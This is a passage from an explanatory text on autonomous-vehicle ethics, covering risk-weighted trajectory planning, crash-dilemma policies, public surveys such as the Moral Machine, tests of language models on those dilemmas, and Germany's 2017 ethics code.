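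Another formula converts the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

*H* is the probability of an injury rated "serious" or worse on a standard medical scale. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. c₂ depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

Geisslinger and colleagues left out age and sex, in line with official guidelines, and declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But the scale still implies a judgement, because it gives a score of 1 both to a crash that is certain to break someone's thigh and to one that is certain to kill them. Leaving out age also makes the estimates less accurate, since an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to suffer a serious injury at the same speed.

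For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause at each moment of the trajectory, and keeps the highest result as that person's risk. It doesn't add the results up, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at two moments a tenth of a second apart are not independent.

### The cap and the cost function

The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest level contains those the car cannot physically drive, the second those that lead to a predicted collision, and the third those that exceed a cap called the "maximum acceptable risk". The remaining trajectories are valid and form the highest level. The planner chooses from the highest level that contains any trajectories, so it still has an option when every trajectory exceeds the cap.

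Valid trajectories compete on risk, progress and comfort. If there are none, the planner ignores progress and comfort and considers only risk. The cost of risk is a weighted sum:

J(risk) = w₁ × T + w₂ × E + w₃ × M − w₁ × F/n

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how much each term counts, and *n* is the number of people.

- *T*, total risk, is the sum of everyone's risk divided by *n*. A utilitarian would minimise this term.
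- *E*, equality, is the average difference in risk between any two people.
- *M*, the worst-off term, is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- *F*, responsibility, is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by *r*, a number from 0 to just under 1 for how far that person is responsible for the danger.

The 2022 version of the paper misprints the last term of the formula as a second copy of total risk, although the text makes clear that it should be responsibility. That version also omits the division by *n*. Geisslinger's dissertation gives the formula as shown here.

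### A choice between two trajectories

Suppose the car can pass a cyclist in two ways. Trajectory A stays closer to the cyclist, and trajectory B swings further out towards oncoming traffic. The risks are invented and much higher than on an ordinary ride, and the example includes only the car's occupant and the cyclist.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 0.001 | 0.004 |
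| Cyclist's risk | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Total risk divided by two (*T*) | 0.0055 | 0.0060 |
| Difference between the two (*E*) | 0.009 | 0.004 |

A is better by 0.0005 on total risk, and B is better by 0.005 on equality. With the worst-off term set to zero, the choice changes from A to B when equality's weight reaches one tenth of total risk's. Someone who thinks of equality as a minor correction might give it one twentieth, in which case the software would choose A and the car would pass close to the cyclist. A risk cap of 0.009 would rule out A whatever the weights, because the cyclist's risk on A exceeds it.

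Calculating the worst-off term requires the harm as well as the risk. Suppose the cyclist's 0.010 on A is a 2% chance of harm 0.5, and the 0.008 on B is a 1% chance of harm 0.8, because the car would be going faster. The term then favours A, where the worst possible injury is milder, although the cyclist's overall risk is higher there. Since the term ignores probability, it is also much larger than the others, and the two trajectories differ by 0.3 on harm but by only 0.005 on equality. The formula raises the harm to the power γ to shrink the term. But if γ is 10, for example, 0.5 becomes 0.001 and 0.8 becomes 0.107, so a harm 1.6 times as large counts about 110 times as much. An engineer's choice of γ can therefore change the car's behaviour as much as the choice of weights.

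The researchers divided by the number of people so that the weights would mean the same in any scene. But this also makes the cyclist's danger count less against a delay when more bystanders are present. If eight pedestrians are standing safely on the pavement next to the cyclist, the total-risk term for A falls from 0.0055 to 0.0011, while the penalty for waiting behind the bicycle stays the same. The cap does not have this problem, because it does not average one person's risk with anyone else's.

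Geisslinger tested a cap on risk on a simulated country road, where the car came up behind a slow scooter with heavy traffic approaching. Without a cap, the car overtook, accepting more risk the further its speed fell below its target. With a cap of one in ten million, it stayed behind, even though nobody had programmed a rule about scooters or passing distances. When Geisslinger shortened the planner's view ahead from two seconds to one, the planner could no longer properly assess the danger of overtaking. Even two seconds seems short, since the robotaxi that passed a cyclist at 40 km/h needed 4.3 seconds.

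### Less protection for people at fault

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if they helped to cause the danger. To decide this, the planner works out the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, for example because the cyclist would have to run a red light to get there, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible. It also assigns responsibility to a driver who might run into the car from behind. People in motor vehicles always get a small share of responsibility, because their vehicles' weight makes the road more dangerous.

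If the cyclist in the example is half responsible, so that *r* is 0.5, total risk favours A by 0.001 instead of 0.0005. The weight on equality must then reach one fifth of the weight on total risk, rather than one tenth, before the car gives the cyclist more room. The discount applies only to the total-risk term, so the equality and worst-off terms still count the cyclist's risk in full.

Geisslinger warns of a "substantial danger" in subtracting this term, which is why the division by *n* matters. In a scene with two people, each person's risk has a weight of one half in the total-risk term. If *r* were 0.8 and the planner subtracted it undivided, the cyclist's weight would be 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Judged on total risk alone, a plan that put the cyclist in more danger would then rank better. With the division and *r* below 1, the weight can shrink but never becomes negative.

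The researchers give two reasons for the discount. They think it fair that people who create a risk should bear more of it, and they want to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of self-driving cars and relying on them to stop. The second reason is weak because pedestrians cannot see the value of *r*, and the possibility of dying already strongly deters anyone who thinks about the consequences.

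Fairness is a more serious argument, but it requires the car to know why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for their life, and that the software has too little information to tell them apart. The robotaxi's sensors may also miss the cause of someone's behaviour, for instance when a cyclist swerves across a line to avoid a car door hidden behind a parked van. The discount would also apply to children who run into the road, whom few people would want to protect less.

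Nobody has shown that the discount makes anyone safer. The researchers did not specify values for *r* and left the term out of their simulations. A team that likes the rest of the planner could set *r* to zero for pedestrians and cyclists without losing any benefit shown in the tests.

### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had built others by hand to be dangerous. For comparison, they also ran a selfish planner that minimised only its own vehicle's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. With equal weights on the first three terms, their planner put pedestrians and cyclists at clearly lower risk than the selfish planner did, judging by the 100 highest risks for each group. But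 the harm to people outside the car in the crashes that occurred was similar, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes.

Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights from a survey, roughly 53% for total risk, 35% for the worst-off term and 12% for equality. He also tested each term alone. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes, with each person's harm scored on the scale from 0 to 1. The figures for people in other vehicles are the totals for everyone outside the car minus those for pedestrians and cyclists.

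| Planner | Car's own occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

The selfish planner caused more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the combined one, and reduced harm to its own occupants only slightly. Its total harm was almost as low, so a regulator who looked only at the total would hardly notice the difference. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns of the same problem with counting only crashes.

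But the table gives only weak support for combining the principles. The planner that minimised total risk alone did less harm overall than the combined planner and only slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists. The worst-off term alone left pedestrians and cyclists with more harm than the selfish planner did, probably because a planner that ignores probability will accept a likely injury to avoid a very unlikely one that is slightly worse.

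The cap changed total harm more than the choice between the selfish and combined planners did. Adding a cap of one in 100,000 to the combined planner lowered the total from 15.21 to 12.00 and left the division between groups largely unchanged. Tightening the cap to one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that this increase is partly an artefact of the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and never brake for the car, so the vehicle behind may hit it if it slows down or stops to be safe.

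That limitation affects all the figures. The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary traffic, so nobody can convert the totals into injuries per kilometre. The totals of 3.41 and 1.50 could come from just a few crashes, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

### Whether the principles belong together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to how the planner uses ethical principles in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. They argued, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

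The worst-off term applies a principle outside its original context. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should arrange its basic institutions, which affect people's whole lives, so that its worst-off members do as well as possible. A planner that minimises the worst possible injury over the next two seconds protects whoever might suffer that injury, even if that person is in very little danger. In the invented example, the term favoured the trajectory that was riskier for the cyclist.

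Geisslinger and colleagues seem not to have published a direct reply, but in his dissertation Geisslinger defends combining principles that conflict. He argues that each principle leads to unacceptable choices by itself. For example, software that followed only the equality principle would choose certain and maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats both alike. He also found that the principles conflict in simulated driving. They usually led to similar trajectories, but in some scenarios the trajectories were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

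This is a fair defence against anyone who wants a single principle, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right way to resolve a conflict. In a sum, a large enough reduction in total risk can outweigh any inequality, so the planner could put one cyclist in great danger to make many other people slightly safer. Someone who believes there is a limit to the risk one may impose on a stranger would reject this for any set of weights. Only the cap works as such a limit, and Geisslinger and colleagues left its value open.

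### Risk from the other person's side

Two people in the same near-miss can face different risks. A collision between a car and a lorry does more harm to the people in the car. Road users may also differ in how well they can predict each other. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, its software may predict exactly what will happen, while the other driver is surprised.

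Tolksdorf and colleagues, at universities in the Netherlands and Germany, built a planner that estimates the risk of a collision separately from the perspectives of the car and the other road user. They criticise the Munich planner for considering only the car's perspective. The criticism is partly unfair, because the Munich planner's harm model does estimate different injuries for a driver and a cyclist in the same collision. But its collision probabilities depend only on how well the car can predict other people, not on how well they can predict the car.

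The tests compared three versions of the planning software. The egoistic version minimised risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic version minimised risk from the perspective of the other road users, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to keep to a planned route and speed. The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges, and 65 from recordings of an American highway.

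With the collective version, the car's own risk cost was 7.5 to 8.7% higher than with the egoistic one, and the risk cost of each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3% lower. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. The collective car covered only about 1% less distance on average in the T-junction scenarios. The altruistic version had the worst overall results. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

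The collective car also adjusted its driving to how well others could predict its path, much as a considerate human driver does. In one merging scenario, it took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and slowed down to use a larger gap behind them when they could not.

No good models yet exist for estimating how uncertain other people are about a self-driving car's next move. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore assigned a low, moderate or high uncertainty by hand, and gave every road user in a scenario the same value. On a real street, a driver who has watched the car for ten seconds is much less uncertain than a cyclist who has just come round a corner, and the car would have to distinguish between them.

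The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car either. A real driver who saw the car begin to turn might slow down, which could shrink or widen the gap between the versions. The percentages measure the risk the planner calculates, not injuries. A planner designed to minimise a number will usually reduce it, so the more informative result is how little extra risk the car had to accept. The results do not separate pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles, so they cannot confirm what the Munich simulations suggested about a selfish planner.

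### Who may set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that the weights and the cap should come from a consensus among all road users. Geisslinger's survey was an attempt to start forming one. It had nine questions, and each offered two ways of dividing risk between two unnamed people. For example, one option might give the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leave the second unharmed, while the other might give the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. The questions didn't mention cars or cyclists, so participants could not favour their own kind of road user.

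Geisslinger had 247 participants after removing people who clicked through too quickly. For about 81% of them, some set of weights on the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The model therefore seems to capture much of how these people thought. But they disagreed widely about the weights, and 80% of them were men, most in their twenties or thirties and from Germany. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average of their answers is a compromise rather than a consensus. Without the worst-off term, the average weights would make the planner choose trajectory B in the example, unless the cyclist was more than about 60% responsible.

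The survey also leaves engineers to decide how to handle responsibility and the cap, which it did not ask about. Because γ determines the size of the worst-off term, whoever sets γ also decides how much the participants' 35% affects the car's planning.

Geisslinger and colleagues mention letting individuals choose their own settings. This would be reasonable for comfort, but passengers who chose more protection for themselves would impose risk on cyclists who had no say. Manufacturers have the same conflict of interest, and according to Geisslinger, European Union rules from 2022 already forbid makers of fully automated vehicles to prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. Public authorities are therefore the best candidates to set at least the cap, since they already accept some risk on everyone's behalf when they set speed limits.

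Authorities would still have to decide how far to follow public opinion. In a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that neither ethical theory nor a majority of laypeople should decide alone, and that regulation "needs to talk to code". Hölzer agrees but complains that the book barely explains how. The Munich formulas are useful here even to people who reject them, because a parliament can debate a numerical limit on a cyclist's risk far more easily than thousands of lines of software.

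No company is publicly known to use such a planner. In 2023, the Technical University of Munich announced that it would test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023), but Geisslinger's dissertation still describes this as future work. The prototype was also too slow for a car that needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. By Geisslinger's figures, evaluating 100 trajectories in a scene with five other road users would take almost 0.4 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. Faster code and hardware could probably solve this, since the computer can evaluate the trajectories in parallel.

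Geisslinger doubts that authorities could oblige manufacturers to use a particular algorithm. He suggests they could instead require companies to disclose how their software handles ethical questions, or test how the cars behave. Disclosure would work poorly for end-to-end systems, which may have no such weights to disclose. For a test, an authority could choose situations in which the principles lead to different paths, such as a lane between a lorry and a cyclist, and measure where the car drives. The test would need many runs because Geisslinger found that the selfish and combined planners' paths are hard to tell apart in any single scenario.

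## Programming for collisions that cannot be avoided

A planner that weighs everyone's risk still has to pick a trajectory when every option ends in a collision. Suppose a boulder falls in front of a self-driving car that is going too fast to stop. The car can hit the boulder, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. Milford and colleagues put this case to 46 experts for *All things equal*, and the experts disagreed. A development team cannot leave the question open, because the software will do something even if the team never considered the case.

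### Five policies

The simplest policy is to brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral student, argues that this should be the default. Braking softens the collision whoever is in the way. Swerving may take the car towards people its sensors missed or drivers who react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may lose grip or roll over.

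Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a case in which a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Staying on course would kill both, while swerving left would kill only the child and swerving right only the mother.

A team could instead program the car to minimise expected injury. If the estimates are good, this policy hurts the fewest people, and someone who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian would have a reason to choose it. But a small error in an estimate can change what the car does. In an invented example, two people are in the road, and each has a 20% chance of serious injury if the car brakes in its lane, so the expected number of serious injuries is 0.4. If the car swerves, it has a 50% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have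 a 70% chance of serious injury. The expected number is then 0.35, so the car swerves. If the true chance of hitting the pedestrian was 60%, the expected number was really 0.42, and the error led the car to endanger a bystander. The policy also favours hitting whoever has the best protection, such as a cyclist who wears a helmet over one who doesn't.

Programming a car to protect its occupants first is more defensible than its reputation suggests. A car has good information about where its occupants are and how well their seat belts will protect them, and much less about anyone outside. People may also refuse to ride in a car that could sacrifice them, and more people could die if they keep driving themselves instead. In the worst case, though, the policy would allow a car to hit a group of children to spare one belted adult a crash into a wall.

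The opposite policy is to protect uninvolved people first, because passengers chose the trip and benefit from it, unlike someone on the pavement. But the car may then kill a family riding in it to spare one bystander, and the children didn't choose the trip either. The team also has to define "uninvolved", which is easy for a person on the pavement but harder for one on a pedestrian crossing.

The car could also follow traffic law regardless of the number of victims. Everyone could then know in advance what it would do, and no programmer would have to rank lives. At worst, several people would die for a minor offence such as crossing in the wrong place. One of the experts went further and would program the car to hit whoever was breaking the law. That policy is much harsher, because the car would aim at offenders rather than stay in its lane.

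The table compares the policies in three cases. In each case, the car has one occupant, the people in the road stepped out unlawfully, and any collision is fatal.

| Policy | Five people in the road, one on the pavement | Boulder in the road, one person on the pavement | Five people in the road, a wall beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Hits the five | Hits the boulder | Hits the five |
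| Minimise expected injury | Hits the one | No preference | Hits the wall |
| Occupants first | No preference | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the five |
| Uninvolved people first | Hits the five | Hits the boulder | Depends on whether the five count as uninvolved |
| Traffic law | Hits the five | Hits the boulder | Hits the five |

Braking in lane and obeying traffic law lead to the same action in all three cases, and protecting uninvolved people leads to a different one only if the five count as uninvolved. People with different moral views can therefore agree on braking much of the time. Braking also works when the car can't tell how many people are ahead.

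### Whether such cases matter

Many engineers and philosophers think these cases have received far too much attention. One of their arguments is that a car with enough room to choose could usually have braked, and a rough calculation shows how far this is true. As before, the car reacts in half a second (*t*) and its tyres can provide 7 metres per second squared (*a*), which it can use for braking or for steering but not fully for both. To miss a pedestrian, the car must move about 2 metres sideways (*w*). From speed *v*, the distance it needs is:

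swerving distance = vt + v√(2w/a)

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 17 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 35 m |

At 30 km/h, a car needs less distance to avoid a pedestrian by braking than by swerving. At 50 km/h, swerving could save a pedestrian whom braking could not only if that person were between 17 and 21 metres away. A braking car would hit that pedestrian at 24 km/h or less, whereas a car that used all its grip to steer would hit a bystander in its new path at nearly 50 km/h. On city streets, the choice is therefore rarely between one death and another. The argument is weaker at 100 km/h, where swerving takes 34 metres less than braking and a braking car might still hit someone at almost 80 km/h.

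Critics also object that the thought experiments assume knowledge no car has. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Paulo and Kirchmair defend such examples in their 2025 book as a way to isolate a moral question from distracting detail. Hölzer accepts that philosophers may do this, but points out that the book also advises regulators, who must deal with the probabilities the examples leave out.

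In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) argued that even unlikely events are bound to happen once millions of self-driving cars are on the road. Whether they are right depends on the size of the fleet. American drivers have a fatal crash about once every 140 million kilometres. Suppose that in one in 1,000 of these crashes the driver had a real choice of whom to hit, which is a guess, and that self-driving cars met such cases equally often. Waymo, with 26 million rides a year at 10 kilometres each, would then have less than one case every 500 years. If self-driving cars did all of America's driving, there would be one about every ten days.

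Bonnefon and his co-authors added that the software needs a decision rule even if the situation never arises. Any code does set a policy, but the team doesn't have to write a special rule for crashes. It can run a few hundred such scenes in simulation to see what its ordinary penalties lead to. This takes little effort, so the rarity of these cases doesn't justify skipping it.

Some people who take the dilemmas seriously see the same problem in routine driving. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, expects it to arise many times a day. Azim Shariff, who worked on the two best-known public studies, made a similar point to Inside Science.

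### What the public said about sacrificing passengers

For the earlier of those studies, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 participants who received 25 cents. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

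People were much less keen to own such a car. Asked to imagine a family member in the car with them, participants rated their likelihood of buying one that minimised casualties at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of the government requiring sacrifice. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the sale of cars that prevent most crashes.

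That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The participants were imagining a product they could not yet buy, just after reading scenarios in which it killed them, and the researchers warned that opinion might change. Most people who use driverless cars today hire them for single rides, which is a smaller commitment than buying one. The surveys do show that people approve of a sacrifice more readily when someone else would make it, and a company should expect the same of its customers.

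### The Moral Machine and its critics

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors pairs of fatal accidents involving a self-driving car and asked which the car should choose. By 2018 it had collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and regions, according to Paulo and colleagues. The accidents varied in nine ways, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used statistics to work out how much each of these affected the choices.

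Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to save people who were crossing legally, people of high status, the physically fit, and women. The results fell into Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, but Hölzer notes that too few Africans took part to form a group of their own.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the website forced people to discriminate, because a visitor who thought a car should ignore sex had no way to say so. They asked 2,352 British and American participants directly how cars should behave, and gave only some of them the option of treating both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of participants without that option chose to save women, while 97.9% of those with it chose equal treatment.

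*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine project, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which made equality sound painless. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in another survey, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status.

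Awad and colleagues also published data from 585,531 visitors who had stated their preferences on sliders, where the midpoint meant equality. Most still leaned towards saving the young, larger groups and people crossing legally. Equality was the most common answer on sex, fitness and social status, although the same people had favoured the rich when choosing between accidents. This is a good reply on age and group size, but each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier forced choices, which may have influenced where people left it.

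The number of lives at stake matters most for programming, and later writers have disagreed about what the public wants on this question. According to Paulo and Kirchmair's book, 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equality. Hölzer suspects that the book reversed the figures and that 81.6% chose equality. The book is probably right, because Awad and colleagues report that the number of lives was the only question in the first survey on which equality was not the most common answer. The only substantial change that Bigman and Gray name in the second survey concerns lawfulness.

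Telling a car to treat people equally also doesn't tell it which way to steer, so Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants specific rules that ignore personal features. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76% of the time, ahead of a random choice (67%) and alternating between the two kinds of victim (61%). Participants chose one of these impartial rules in 90% of cases involving a man and a woman, but in only 41% of those involving a child and an elderly person. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, 77% and then 61% wanted cars to ignore age. Because the results change so much with the wording, a team can't claim that the public has decided the matter.

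The Moral Machine researchers didn't want policy simply to follow their results. According to Martinho and colleagues, they also argued that officials shouldn't ignore public preferences, because officials would find it hard to explain why children get no special protection. Engineers can give children that protection before a crash by programming the car to drive slowly near them, without ever programming it to choose an older person as the victim.

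### Language models and the same dilemmas

Researchers have since put these dilemmas to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of such models on up to 10,000 written scenarios each. Takemoto measured how strongly each of the nine features affected a model's choices, and combined the differences from the human averages into a single distance, *D*. It shrank as the number of parameters, *S*, grew:

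D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human averages. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was greater among smaller models.

Takemoto treats this closeness to the human averages as better moral judgement, which is doubtful. Those averages come from the forced choices that Bigman and Gray criticised, and they include preferences for saving women and people of high status. A model that matched them perfectly would break the German rule against choosing victims by personal features. A car would also have only a fraction of a second to decide, which leaves little time for lengthy reasoning.

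*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a test based on the 2016 surveys. The test asks a model to choose between protecting passengers and minimising casualties, sometimes as a passenger itself and sometimes with relatives or colleagues on board. The results could show whether models, like people, approve of sacrificing others but not themselves, though they wouldn't show engineers which policy is right.

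### What 46 experts thought

Milford and colleagues questioned 46 experts, of whom 33 had direct experience of developing self-driving vehicles, ten had worked on related automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators. The 24 experts in the Swiss group appear to be the same people as in the 2024 interviews, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Besides the boulder scenario, the experts considered a car that comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers then changed the details to test each expert's first answer, for example by adding people or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

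| Response to the changes | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their minds on both cases | 8 |
| Changed on neither | 13 |
| Changed on the pedestrians only | 6 |
| Changed on the boulder only | 2 |
| Wavered without committing to a new answer | 11 |
| Gave no usable answer | 6 |

Seventeen experts mentioned the number of lives, the most common reason for changing or keeping an answer. Some had practical motives, such as one who thought the car should steer away from a group because a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. A different expert objected to counting lives at all, comparing it to killing a healthy person and using the organs to save others.

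Ten experts relied on the rules of the road. One wanted the car always to stay between the lines, because any list of exceptions would soon be incomplete. Another rejected the idea that a pedestrian could be on the "wrong" side, since streets are public space.

Ten experts also mentioned responsibility, and eight of them held that the car must not hit the person on the pavement, however many passengers it was carrying. One applied this even to child passengers, reasoning that their parents had accepted the danger for them. Five experts cared whether the victims were good people, although a car could not determine this. Three put the occupants first. One of these three had heard from several companies that their highest priority was the survival of the people in the vehicle, but this is anonymous hearsay.

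Because the follow-up questions differed from person to person, the counts don't show that experts value numbers more than rules, as Milford and colleagues acknowledge. They are a little unfair in describing the six experts without usable answers as evasive. One would steer away from the nearer pedestrian to gain braking distance, and another wanted the car to distribute risk rather than pick a victim. An engineer could program either answer more easily than a preference for good people.

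### What the German code allows

The German ethics code of 2017 gives more definite guidance than the experts did. Under rule 7 in BMVI's report, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 covers choices between people and has four parts:

- The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
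- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. The commission's explanation starts from a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not use innocent people as a mere means of saving others. But cars are programmed long before anyone knows who the victims will be, and the commission compared this programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but reduces everyone's risk beforehand. The commission reasoned that programming cars to reduce injuries could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

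Few crash rules would meet that condition. A rule that steers the car towards the smaller group makes people who walk with others safer but puts those who usually walk alone in more danger. Better braking helps both. The code therefore supports measures that make every collision less severe much more clearly than it supports steering towards the smaller group.

The commission couldn't agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them, like the mother and child. It thought that choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable, but recommended further study. It also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, but that the car may not save a passenger at the expense of someone uninvolved. The car should therefore hit the boulder. The code has no clear answer for a case the commission itself discussed,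 in which the car can avoid children playing in the road only by driving off a cliff.

Rule 8 adds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another so that it is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, and a court can decide whether the driver is culpable only afterwards, from the circumstances. The commission wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons from such accidents.

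The code's express ban on sacrificing innocent people for other potential victims is in rule 9 and the commission's explanation of it. Milford and colleagues wrongly attribute it to rule 2, which puts protecting individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations and requires systems to have a positive balance of risks. They also write that experts who favour saving more lives directly oppose rule 2. But rule 9 allows some programming to reduce injuries, so these experts and the code are closer than the paper suggests.

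Parts of the code are now law. According to Hölzer, Germany's 2021 act requires an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. A United Nations regulation allows Level 3 lane-keeping systems to swerve, for example into an empty lane, only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and everyone else. The swerve must not cause a collision with anyone in its predicted path, including bystanders, or force a driver in the next lane to brake harder than they can manage.

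### What companies have disclosed

Companies have published very little about these choices, and Mercedes-Benz's experience may help explain why. In October 2016, press reports quoted a company manager as favouring the people inside the car. Milford and colleagues describe this as an announcement that Mercedes-Benz would design its cars to put occupants ahead of other road users, and note that it drew heavy public criticism. Daimler, then the parent company, denied having made any such decision and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives. These accounts do not establish how any Mercedes car behaves.

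Milford and colleagues also mention a Google patent for positioning a self-driving car within its lane to reduce the risk to the car. The patent shows that engineers had considered putting the car first in a small, everyday way, though it doesn't show that the company uses the method.

Nuro's statement about putting people outside the vehicle first could also apply to a robotaxi between passengers. Robotaxis often drive empty, as the one in the Santa Monica collision did. A company could promise that an empty car will always wreck itself rather than hit someone. The promise would not upset passengers, but it would lead people to ask what the car does when it is carrying passengers.

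Martinho and colleagues concluded from the documents they examined that companies seemed to be pursuing designs with the lowest risk of liability, by relying on traffic rules, quick investigations and software that avoids collisions. Cars designed this way probably brake in lane most of the time, which is reasonable, but outsiders can't check this or see the exceptions.

### A policy that a team could publish

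A team can write its crash policy in a few sentences. The following version takes braking as the default and adds the exceptions that are easiest to defend:

> When a collision is imminent, the vehicle shall brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. It may leave the lane only if the new path is clear of people and the manoeuvre is at least as safe for everyone as braking. It shall accept damage to itself, other property or animals to avoid injuring a person. If it is about to hit several people, it may steer within its lane to hit fewer of them, but it shall never steer towards someone who was not already in danger. It shall not choose between people by age, sex, disability or any other personal feature.

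This policy will sometimes let more people die than necessary, since it forbids the car to hit one bystander to save five people in the road. A team that adopts it should admit this. The reason to accept it is that a car allowed to hit the bystander would often be wrong about the five, the bystander, or whether braking would have been enough, and each mistake would harm a bystander. This argument depends on how well cars can see and predict, so the team should review the policy as those abilities improve.

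Under the ban on personal features, the team should keep the label "child" out of the software that handles imminent collisions. The team should still allow the perception software to recognise children, since the car may need this to slow down near them. Giving people priority over property also has limits. The German commission gave the example of a crash into a road tanker, where the spilled oil could harm people.

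The team then has to check that the car follows the policy. Even with a written rule against steering at bystanders, the planner's ordinary penalties could make the car steer onto the pavement, so the test scenarios should include boulders, walls and groups of different sizes. These tests matter even more for an end-to-end system. The company should also explain the policy to passengers in a sentence or two before they ride, including that the car won't hit a bystander to save them.

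Every time the car predicts a collision it can't avoid, someone should review the ten seconds before, even if nobody was hurt. If the car came round a blind bend too fast to stop for two pedestrians, engineers should make it take blind bends more slowly rather than improve how it chooses between the pedestrians.

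## Relying on safety drivers, remote staff and owners

When engineers can't make a car's software reliable enough by itself, they often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In a test car, this person is a safety driver, a trained employee who must take over when the system makes a mistake. Remote staff help robotaxis, and a car with driver assistance depends on its owner.

### Why people watch reliable automation badly

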